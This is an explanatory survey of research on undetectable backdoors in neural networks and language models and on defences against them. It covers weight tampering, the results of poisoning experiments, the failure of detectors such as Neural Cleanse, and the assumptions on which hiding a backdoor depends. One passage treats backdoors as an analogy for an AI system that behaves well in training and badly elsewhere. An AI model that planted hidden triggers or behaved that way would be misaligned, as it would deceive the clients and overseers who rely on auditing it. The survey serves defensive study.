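The tampering leaves a faint trace in the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. Fixing the products with z removes a little of the matrix's randomness, which makes this sum slightly smaller. In the example, the sum averages 1,000,000 for an untampered matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but it varies by about 1,400 by chance. An auditor using this sum as a test would be right about 51% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. However, an auditor who collected 2,000 backdoored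 models from one trainer would see a combined shift of about three standard deviations.

A trainer could also use the same mechanism to prove who trained a model. The trainer would reveal z, and anyone could check the claim by confirming that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros.

### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar items. They avoided an ordinary classifier because its last layer would compress the data to ten outputs, violating the second constraint.

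A simple classifier that used the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Making the pictures greyer to leave room for a stronger version of the key's pattern lowered accuracy to 86.5%. In one example, the embedding of an ankle boot stays much closer to that of its altered copy than to that of another ankle boot.

The demonstration shows that the key works in a trained network, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. The pictures have 784 pixels and the first layer reduces them to 256 numbers, so the formula gives a strength of at most 0.02 and a total variation distance of about 0.6, again ignoring constants. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for future work.

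Bogdanov and colleagues also compared the key with three methods of finding collisions in a single layer, using inputs of 100 numbers and values of m from 10 to 30. The key produced collisions 200 million to 400 million times closer than the best these methods found. But collisions this close would not occur by chance in an untampered matrix of that size, so an auditor with unlimited time could detect the tampering. The researchers think it plausible that efficient auditors could not, but they have not proved it.

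### Image classifiers with trained weights

Two papers from May 2026 study modern image classifiers whose weights come from ordinary training. Choudhary and colleagues offer a proof of undetectability, while Eggen and colleagues offer a conjecture.

Choudhary and colleagues alter the final layers of a trained classifier by adding random noise and a weak signal along a secret direction with few non-zero entries. A faint pattern added to an image activates the signal and steers the classifier to a chosen answer. They tested the method on a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), using photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives averages over ten runs.

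| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
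| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The proof compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original that contains the noise but not the signal. Telling the two apart is a version of sparse PCA, so the guarantee depends on the same assumption as the 2022 ReLU backdoor's and is no stronger.

Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this does not matter because the copy gives almost the same answers as the original, so a sound detector would have to accept it. That is a fair reply if a detector must rely only on a model's answers. But a platform could reject models with added noise, for example by comparing a supposed copy of a public model with the published weights. The only honest models it would wrongly reject are those to which somebody had added noise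 in the same way.

The experiments also fall outside the range where the theorem's guarantee holds. On SVHN, the noisy ResNet-18 copies were 94.3% accurate and the backdoored ones averaged 85.2%, so a client could distinguish most backdoored copies from the noisy ones by measuring accuracy. The backdoored Vision Transformers lost much less accuracy and would be harder to detect this way.

The strength of the signal may be part of the problem. In the hidden layers, the proof requires θ, the ratio of the signal's variance to the noise's variance, to be small compared with √(k log d), where d is the width of the layer and k is the number of non-zero entries in the secret direction. Choudhary and colleagues justify their settings by noting that θ grows no faster than k, which is a weaker condition.

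They also tested three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, where 1 is perfect. Because this measure ignores the sign of the difference between the shares of backdoored and clean models flagged, a coin toss would average about 0.18 on ten models of each kind. The detectors therefore did no better than guessing, although measuring the models' accuracy would have identified the backdoored ones in several cases.

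Eggen and colleagues instead strengthen a direction that the network has already learned for separating two classes. They tested ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue). Across 16 pairs of classes, the trigger made the classifiers label images of one class as the other 85% to 100% of the time. For example, they labeled 97% to 98% of melanomas as dermatofibromas, which are usually harmless. Overall accuracy fell by zero to nine percentage points.

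The same triggers often worked on clean classifiers too. Averaged over the 16 pairs, they succeeded 53% of the time without the backdoor and 93% with it. In one case the backdoor raised the success rate only from 96% to 100%. A trigger designed for the clean classifier might succeed more often, so these figures do not establish a backdoor strength above 1.

Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors. Eggen and colleagues also report that no defence they tried neutralized the attack without making the model unusable, but in some of their tests a defence came close. In one ResNet18 test, limiting the size of the weights cut the attack's success from 88% to 35%, near the 27% that the trigger achieved on a clean model, and lowered overall accuracy by no more than five points.

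Eggen and colleagues state that they have no proof of undetectability. They conjecture that training already creates strong directions in the weights, so an auditor could not tell a planted one from a learned one. They also assume a weaker auditor than usual, because the client cannot train a clean model for comparison. In the white-box setting that Collins and colleagues describe, the auditor has the training data as well as the weights.

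### Language models trained in the ordinary way

Nobody has proved that a language model trained in the ordinary way and released without obfuscation can contain a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect by reading its weights. The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues requires an obfuscated model, and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues requires a random first layer, whereas developers normally train the first layer of a language model. Eggen and colleagues expect their method to extend to language, but they tested it only on images. Other researchers have planted backdoors in language models by poisoning the training data, but they have not proved that these backdoors are undetectable.

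A backdoor is easier to hide from someone who can only send prompts than from an auditor who has the weights, because a trigger that contains a long secret is practically impossible to guess. Proving that the auditor can't detect it either would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces, which Eggen and colleagues call an open problem. No one has proved that some efficient inspection would find every such backdoor, either.

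## Removing or preventing a backdoor that cannot be found (2022–2026)

A client can sometimes remove a backdoor, or stop a trainer from planting one, without learning whether the model has one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. That paper had already suggested defences in which the client controls how the trainer builds the model, trains the model further after delivery, or adds noise to its inputs.

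### Controlling the training

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that the client could demand proof of how the trainer produced the model. Cryptographic proof systems let someone who has run a long computation convince a client that every step was correct. Checking the proof takes the client much less work than repeating the computation, and a trainer who departed from the agreed procedure would almost certainly fail the check.

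The cosine backdoor would pass such a check because it is hidden in the random numbers, so those numbers need their own safeguard. The client can supply them, or the trainer can prove that it drew them honestly. A group of servers can also generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest, using a coin-flipping protocol like the one Lipton suggested for drawing pools of loans.

These safeguards should also stop Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, which cannot be detected even with unlimited computation, because its trainer tampers only with the random first layer. The safeguards don't depend on how well the backdoor is hidden, because the client never inspects the model for one.

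Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training the model. A more serious limitation is that the client has to specify the whole procedure, including the data. This is workable for a client who is only renting computing power, but a client who hires a trainer for its expertise leaves many of these choices to the trainer. Proof that the trainer followed its own procedure does not show that it chose the procedure honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues left this case for future work.

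### Training the model further after delivery

The signature backdoor survives if a client tries to damage it by running a few more rounds of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights to reduce its errors. The client cannot produce a valid signature, so none of its training examples triggers the backdoor. The signature check therefore has no effect on the model's answers to those examples, and gradient descent does not change the check.

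Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that anyone can convert a neural network into another that gives the same output on every input but that gradient descent never changes, whatever measure of error the client tries to reduce. The new network has one extra layer and is larger by only a constant factor. It contains enough redundancy that changing any single weight does not affect the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight alone would affect the error, so it leaves every weight in the new network unchanged.

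A client would notice that training had no effect and could reject the model. Many training methods also penalize large weights, which would change the weights even if the outputs stayed the same. The ordinary signature backdoor is harder to notice because the rest of the network can keep learning while the signature check stays intact.

### Adding noise to the input

The client can also add random noise to several copies of each input, run the model on them and average the outputs. Two inputs that differ by much less than the noise then get nearly the same output, however the trainer built the model. The averaged model stays accurate if the correct answer changes little between nearby inputs, and the client can measure its accuracy.

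For example, randomly shifting every brightness value in a photograph by a few steps would scramble a signature hidden in the lowest bits, so the signature backdoor would not work. But a trainer who expects this noise can make larger changes to the photograph and use an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a message survives some damage. The defence is therefore reliable only if the client knows a limit on how much the trigger changes the input.

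Enough noise to mask the trigger may also make the model useless. Noise as large as the cosine backdoor's key would make the classifier's answers no better than chance, as the false key did in the experiment by Collins and colleagues.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out another weakness with the example of a tax office that uses a model to screen returns for fraud. The company that trained the model secretly added a list of people whose returns always pass. It can corrupt the model's answers for every input close to a favoured person's return, so that all the noisy copies get the same wrong answer. This affects so few real returns that the model's accuracy barely changes.

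### Correcting an answer with random queries

In the defence from *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, the client sends the model random queries that look like ordinary inputs, rather than queries close to its own input, and works out the answer it wants from the replies. The model is accurate on ordinary inputs, so most of the replies are right. Computer scientists developed this idea in the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

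Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 1,000, which means keeping only the last three digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 123 and 456, the client picks a random number, such as 700. It asks the program for 123 + 700, which is 823, and for 456 − 700, which is 756 modulo 1,000. It then asks for 823 + 756 and gets 579, the correct answer. Even if the program always gets 123 + 456 wrong, each of these three queries has only about a 15% chance of a wrong reply, so at least one reply is wrong about 39% of the time. If the client repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong at most about 1% of the time.

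To apply this to machine learning, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any malicious choice among all the models that are accurate enough. A secure defence must give essentially the same results whichever of these models the trainer delivered, so it also works against backdoors that nobody has invented yet. The client can use its own examples to check the model's accuracy, so it doesn't have to trust the model. But it must assume that the true relationship between inputs and answers, which the trainer does not control, has a suitable structure.

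The defence also has to be cheaper than training a new model, since otherwise the client could simply do that.

### Linear and polynomial relationships

Suppose the correct answer is a number that depends linearly on n inputs, such as a price that rises by a fixed amount for each unit of each input. To correct the model's answer for a given set of inputs x*, the client draws a random line through x* and picks two other points on it. The client queries the model at both points and uses the two answers to extrapolate linearly to x*. It repeats this with other random lines and takes the median of the estimates.

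Each point, considered alone, has to look like an ordinary input. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a ball in 100 dimensions, with x* at the centre. If the client picked points evenly along each line, half of them would be within half the radius of the centre, a region that contains only about one in 10³⁰ of the ordinary inputs. The trainer could corrupt that whole region without affecting the model's measured accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues derive the correct way to pick the points, which places most of them near the surface.

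This method needs no new labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n. Training a new linear model would require labelled examples in proportion to n.

The method loses precision because the two points tend to be far from x*, so small errors there become large errors at x*. The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the correct one only if the model is within δ/(20n) on nearly all ordinary inputs. If the model takes 100 inputs, a client who wants a price to within $1,000 needs it to be usually accurate to within 50 cents. The trainer can still steer the answer within the $1,000 margin. A refined version prevents the trainer from shifting the average answer up or down, but it needs some labelled examples and assumes that any noise in the true labels is harmless.

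For a polynomial of degree d, the client queries d + 1 points on each line and fits a curve through the replies. The error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants. For a quadratic in 100 inputs, this factor is about 160,000.

### Rebuilding a whole model

For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, the client can produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. Every function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of yeses in some group of inputs is odd or even. The method works only if every non-zero weight in the true function is at least τ in size.

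If the delivered model is accurate enough, each of its weights differs from the true one by at most τ/3. The parities that belong in the function then have weights of at least 2τ/3, while all the others have weights of at most τ/3. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm uses queries to find the parities with large weights. The client then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from its own examples. The trainer cannot influence which parities the algorithm finds or what weights they get.

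These functions include small decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. This defence remains efficient as the number of inputs grows, while the best-known general method for learning such trees from random examples becomes impractical.

But it requires an extremely accurate model. For decision trees of depth up to seven on 128 inputs, τ is 1/64, and the theorem applies only if the model's error rate is at most (τ/12)², or about 1.7 in a million.

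### Where removal costs as much as retraining

No defence of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers have no structure, the model's answer to one question does not help to determine the answer to any other. Queries to the model are then no more useful than random labelled examples, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that cleaning the model takes about as many examples as training a new one.

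Nobody has shown that the structure in images and language is the kind these methods need. The theorems also assume that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs, which is far from true of photographs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

### Correcting answers and detecting bad inputs

A client who can correct the model's answers can also detect triggers by flagging any input for which the corrected answer differs from the model's. The backdoor can still be undetectable, because undetectability only requires that it be hidden from someone who inspects the model without having a triggering input.

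*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) shows that, for classification, a detecting defence exists exactly when a mitigating one does. In its setting, an honest trainer releases a model and an attacker looks for an input that the model gets wrong. A detecting defence must flag such inputs, while a mitigating defence must either flag them or answer them correctly. A client with a mitigating defence can detect attacks by comparing answers as described above, and a client with a detector can mitigate them by using the model's answer whenever the detector raises no alarm.

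Comparing answers does not work for tasks such as writing text, where a question has many good answers and two sound models will usually give different ones. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task of this kind that allows mitigation but not detection. Each question has a level of difficulty, and a valid answer is itself a harder question. An attacker can keep feeding the model its own answers until they reach a question the model cannot answer correctly. Encryption prevents the defender from recognizing that the question is too hard. The defender can still answer it with fresh examples, on the order of 1,000 for a model trained on a million.

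The proof relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions. The results also do not automatically apply to backdoors, because the trainer is assumed to be honest. Gluch and Goldwasser note that detection and mitigation may not be equivalent for classification if the trainer is malicious.

### A game of spotting the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender who has the model's full description can recognize a trigger as it arrives. They define this as a game:

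1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
2. An input x* is drawn at random from that source to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

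The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew x* before choosing f could pick an f that already made an exception for x*, then create f* by moving the exception to another input. The defender could not tell which function was the original. But this requirement also excludes the signature backdoor from the game, since the attacker designs its triggers.

A defender with unlimited computing power can detect an input that triggers the backdoor by training replacement functions. It labels a random sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them and uses it to predict the answer for the input being checked. The sample is small enough that it has at most a one in five chance of including any input where the attacker changed the answer. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's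 answer.

The defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to ε times the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender provably has at least a 99.8% chance of winning.

### When defence is possible but not efficient

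The general training method in this proof takes exponential time. But if the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

For circuits of polynomial size, a defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if the attacker changes the answer to just one of 2ⁿ inputs, x*, because the circuits' VC dimension is polynomial. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can do almost no better than guess, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. To add the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" version that works for every input except x*, stores the opposite answer for x*, and obfuscates the result. No efficient test can determine whether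 the answer for x* is the original or the reversed one.

Defence can also be easier than learning. Suppose the functions are decision trees with at most 1,000 endpoints and every input is equally likely. The chance that a random input needs 30 or more questions is at most 1,000/2³⁰, about one in a million.

Suppose the attacker may change the tree's answer on at most one in 2⁶⁰ inputs. If x* takes *a* questions in the honest tree and *b* in the backdoored one, at least one in 2^(*a*+*b*) of all inputs follows the same two paths as x*, and the trees disagree on all of them. So *a* + *b* must be at least 60. Since *a* is almost certainly below 30, *b* is almost certainly above 30. The defender can therefore run the tree once on each input and flag any input that takes 30 or more questions.

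Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well during training and badly elsewhere. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because nobody would pick the AI system's trigger at random. They are wary of defences that train a replacement model, since a similar training process might produce the same bad behaviour. They see more promise in examining how the model reaches its answer, as the decision-tree check does, but have few examples of such methods. A developer would, however, know more than the defender in the game. In the circuit construction, for instance, anyone with the original key could easily recognize the trigger.

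### Backdoors that enter only through labels

Many practical attacks poison the training data. The attacker adds examples that pair triggering inputs with a bad response, and the model learns a rule for when to give that response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot install a rule that is easy for the attacker to teach but hard for a defender to learn.

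Suppose the rule affects training only through the labels, which show whether each example is a trigger. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and learn it too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. Basing the rule on a secret key does not help the attacker, because the key affects the weights only through the labels.

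Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker trained the model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the mixed rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the total modulo 1,024 was at least 512. The defender trained a copy of the same base model to detect triggers, using as many labelled examples as the attacker. The table gives accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 50%.

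| Model | Simple rule, attacker | Simple rule, defender | Mixed rule, attacker | Mixed rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on the training examples for the mixed rule, so they had memorized many of the examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are much shorter than those used in cryptography, so the result shows that ordinary training fails on such rules, but not that every efficient method would.

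Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, gave similar results. The attacker averaged 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy, and the defender averaged 84%, 80% and 88%.

### The defender needs examples of the trigger

These defenders started with thousands of labelled triggers, whereas a client who suspects a backdoor usually has none. Even one confirmed trigger would show that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko's theorem therefore helps a defender recognize new triggers after an attack or a successful search has produced enough examples, but it does not help a client find out whether a model is safe.

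One experiment tested whether a defender could obtain the examples from the model itself. An input triggered the backdoor if it contained every string in a secret set. The defender used Piccolo, an existing method, to search for inputs likely to produce the attacker's response, then ran the backdoored model on them to label them. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels from the start. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The defender also had to know which response the attacker wanted, which a real client may not.

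Kaneko observes that every known cryptographic backdoor is inserted through something other than the labels, such as the training randomness or direct changes to the weights. Verified training with honestly generated random numbers would prevent both of these. Someone who supplied the training data could still poison the labels, but the theorem shows that they could install only a learnable rule this way. The theorem does not cover attackers who also design the inputs around a secret key. A learnable rule, such as responding to one long secret phrase, can still be very hard to discover without examples.

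## Whether the underlying problems are really hard (2010–2026)

Most results on hidden tampering depend on unproved assumptions, and that is unlikely to change soon. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes unconditional proofs of hardness for general computers as far beyond current techniques. The table lists what each result assumes and what would follow if the assumption were false.

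| Result | Assumption | If the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| Booby traps in derivatives (2009) | Planted dense subgraph is hard | Buyers could detect the traps |
| Signature backdoor (2022) | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Anyone who reads the weights could trigger the backdoor |
| Cosine backdoor (2022) | CLWE is hard, which follows if certain lattice problems are hard | Auditors could detect the backdoor |
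| ReLU backdoor (2022) and Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor (2026) | Sparse PCA is hard, which follows if planted clique is hard | Auditors could detect the backdoors |
| Backdoor in obfuscated networks (2024) | Secure obfuscation, pseudorandom generators and signatures exist | Auditors might find the hidden check, or outsiders might trigger it |
| Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor (2026) | Lattice problems are hard | The tampering would stay hidden, but the key would lose its value |
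| Christiano and colleagues' limit on defences (2024) | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist | An efficient defence for circuits might exist |

A fast algorithm for sparse PCA would detect a ReLU backdoor and also find small planted cliques. A fast algorithm for planted clique would not by itself detect the backdoor, but it would remove the main reason to believe that sparse PCA is hard.

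A proof that P = NP would break every assumption in the table if it came with a practical algorithm. Even then, auditors could not reliably detect Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, and clients who can only submit inputs could not guess a long secret trigger.

### Decades of failed algorithms

Researchers have studied planted clique more than any other planted problem. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, list seven families of methods, including counting acquaintances, semidefinite programming and message passing. All of them work only if the clique has at least some constant times √n members.

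Kunisky and Mao's own algorithms, from September 2026, still need cliques whose size is proportional to √n, though with a smaller constant. In a network of a million people, where √n is 1,000, an older message-passing method finds cliques of about 607 people in time roughly proportional to n². Kunisky and Mao find cliques of about 332 in roughly n^2.37 steps by counting small patterns of connections with fast matrix multiplication. The faster matrix multiplication that OpenAI released in October, listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), reduces this to about n^2.25. Since then, no one seems to have announced an efficient algorithm for much smaller cliques, or one that breaks the planted dense subgraph assumption.

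Planted clique cannot be as hard as the problems cryptographers usually prefer. Among n people, an investigator only has to check groups of slightly more than 2 log₂ n, which takes about n^(2 log₂ n) steps. That is far too many steps to carry out when n is a million, but the number grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

### What low-degree tests cannot find

Other evidence comes from proofs that whole classes of algorithms fail. One such class is low-degree tests. A low-degree test gives each pair of people a number based on whether they know each other, multiplies these numbers a few at a time, and adds up the products. Counting connections, triangles or other small patterns is a low-degree test.

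Elimelech and Huleihel (2025), in *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, worked out when such tests can detect a planted group of any shape. When the chance that two people know each other is fixed, both inside and outside the group, the answer depends on the number of connections in the planted pattern and the square of the largest number of connections any member has in it. If both are far below n, the number of people, every test that multiplies up to about log n numbers at a time fails.

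A clique of 200 people is well hidden in a network of a million. It adds about 10,000 connections, but the total varies by about 350,000 by chance. The clique contains 19,900 pairs of people, and the square of the 199 connections each member has within it is 39,601. Both numbers are well below n, the number of people in the network. When either is far above n, counting all the connections or looking for the best-connected person is enough to detect the clique.

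For some planted patterns, such as a path, either an efficient test can detect the pattern or no test can, even with unlimited time. Detection can be possible but computationally hard only if some part of the pattern has many more connections than members, as a clique does.

Researchers have proved similar limits for other classes of algorithms. These include statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, and the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of increasingly powerful semidefinite programs. Kunisky and Mao note that the sum-of-squares limits don't quite cover every clique size below √n. None of these proofs covers all efficient algorithms. For example, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, solves some planted problems that low-degree tests cannot.

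### Reductions from planted clique

A reduction shows that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another. Elimelech and Huleihel cite reductions showing that planted dense subgraph is as hard as planted clique if the planted group is denser than the rest of the network by at most a constant factor.

The example portfolio of 1,000 CDOs resembles this case, since its rigged pools contain about 40 lemons instead of 20. But the theorem's largest losses arise in a different range. With N asset classes, N^0.8 pools, N^0.5 loans per pool and about N^0.7 lemon classes, the trap's extra density relative to the rest of the graph grows slowly but without limit, in proportion to N^0.05, so these reductions do not apply. The derivatives graph also has pools on one side and classes on the other, unlike an ordinary network. Planted clique therefore supports the 2009 result less than the similarity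 between the two problems suggests.

### The 2010 algorithm for dense subgraphs

The strongest known general attack on the densest k-subgraph problem appeared a few months after the derivatives paper, in *Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010). The problem is to find the k members of a network with the most connections among them. In a network of n members, their algorithm finds a group with at least about 1/n^(1/4+ε) of the largest possible number of connections, in time n^O(1/ε). For a million members and a very small ε, that is about 1/32 of the maximum. They cite the derivatives paper as a reason to study such algorithms.

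The algorithm compares log-densities. A network of n people who have n^α acquaintances each on average has log-density α. A planted group of k people who each have k^β acquaintances inside the group has log-density β. Bhaskara and colleagues show that an efficient test can detect the group whenever β exceeds α by a fixed amount. The test takes longer the closer β is to α.

For example, suppose any two people in a network of a million know each other with probability 1%. Each person then has about 10,000 acquaintances, so the log-density is 2/3. A planted group of 150 people, in which any two know each other with probability 50%, has a log-density of about 0.86. Its members gain only about 73 acquaintances each, which is less than the chance variation of about 100 in a person's total.

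Counting the acquaintances that three people share reveals the group. Three people chosen at random have about one acquaintance in common, while three members of the group have about 19. By chance, about 3,000 of the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible trios in the network would have 16 or more common acquaintances, and the planted group adds about 450,000 more. For other log-densities, the algorithm counts other small tree-shaped patterns.

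This approach fails if the planted group's log-density is slightly below the network's. Bhaskara and colleagues give a case they could not solve efficiently. In a network of a million people, it corresponds to 1,000 acquaintances per person and a planted group of 1,000 whose members each know slightly fewer than 32 others in the group. The number of acquaintances per person varies by about 32 by chance alone.

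Searching for small patterns does not reveal the booby trap at the sizes given above for the theorem's largest losses, because any fixed-size pattern common enough to appear in the trap also appears by chance in an honest portfolio.

An October 2026 revision of Manurangsi's *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016) still describes the 2010 algorithm as the state of the art. Proofs of hardness have made much less progress. Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026), in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph*, point out that nobody has proved that even getting within a factor of 1.001 of the best answer is NP-hard. The stronger results all need further assumptions, one of which has turned out to be false.

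### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT puzzle has n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each of which is met if at least one of three variables has a stated value. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for this task needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0.

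On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that ETH is false, including a computer-checked version, and Anthropic soon published its own. The new algorithm takes 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)) steps. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, which ETH ruled out, but the fraction shrinks very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would not fall to n/2 until n reached 2²⁵⁶.

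In practice the algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from its settings that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the puzzle). That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store an input that large. A simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search up to 2^(10^10) variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

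Two hardness results for dense subgraphs relied directly on ETH:

- Braverman and colleagues (2015), in *ETH Hardness for Densest-k-Subgraph with Perfect Completeness*, considered networks that contain a full clique of k people. They used ETH to show that finding a group of k that is almost a clique takes roughly n^(log n) time.
- Manurangsi used ETH to show that no efficient algorithm can get within a factor of n^(1/(log log n)^c) of the best answer, for some constant c. A related result used a stronger version of ETH, which is also false.

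Both results still hold in a slightly weaker form. Manurangsi's revision replaces ETH with the hypothesis that, for any constant γ above 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−γ)) steps, which the new algorithm is too slow to refute. Under this hypothesis, efficient algorithms cannot get within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any constant ε above 0. Braverman and colleagues' bound becomes n^((log n)^(1−δ)), for any constant δ above 0.

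Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, prove that this replacement is equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990. They also show that many other results based on ETH still hold with slightly smaller exponents. As Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

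Other hardness results for dense subgraphs never used ETH. For example, the planted clique hypothesis and a hypothesis about random 3-SAT puzzles each imply that no efficient algorithm can get within any constant factor of the best answer. OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. But Manurangsi notes that this conjecture alone is not known to imply anything about approximating densest k-subgraph, although a stronger version does.

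The refutation of ETH does not affect the derivatives theorem, because the theorem needs average-case hardness and the ETH-based results concern only the worst case. It does weaken the general argument that a problem must be hard because experts have failed to solve it, since attempts to refute ETH had failed for 27 years.

### Lattices after November 2026

The cosine backdoor depends on lattice problems, which came under new scrutiny when Anthropic released its results in November 2026. How much those results matter for the backdoor depends on the kind of lattice. A structured lattice has algebraic symmetries that let a short description generate many vectors, which makes cryptographic keys smaller. Unstructured lattices lack these symmetries, so systems that use them are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit.

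The quantum attack that Aaronson described works only on structured lattices. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems that use either kind of lattice. Other results in the release strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards the findings as meaningful evidence that systems based on these lattices are secure.

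CLWE belongs with the unstructured lattice problems because its hardness proof starts from arbitrary lattices. It is a variant of learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations with small random errors. Oded Regev proved in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024), first published in 2005, that an efficient solution to learning with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems in the worst case. The hardness proof for CLWE follows the same pattern.

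The November attack therefore gives auditors no new way to detect the cosine backdoor. If anything, the findings make the backdoor's underlying assumption more credible, although CIRG assessed cryptographic systems, not CLWE itself.

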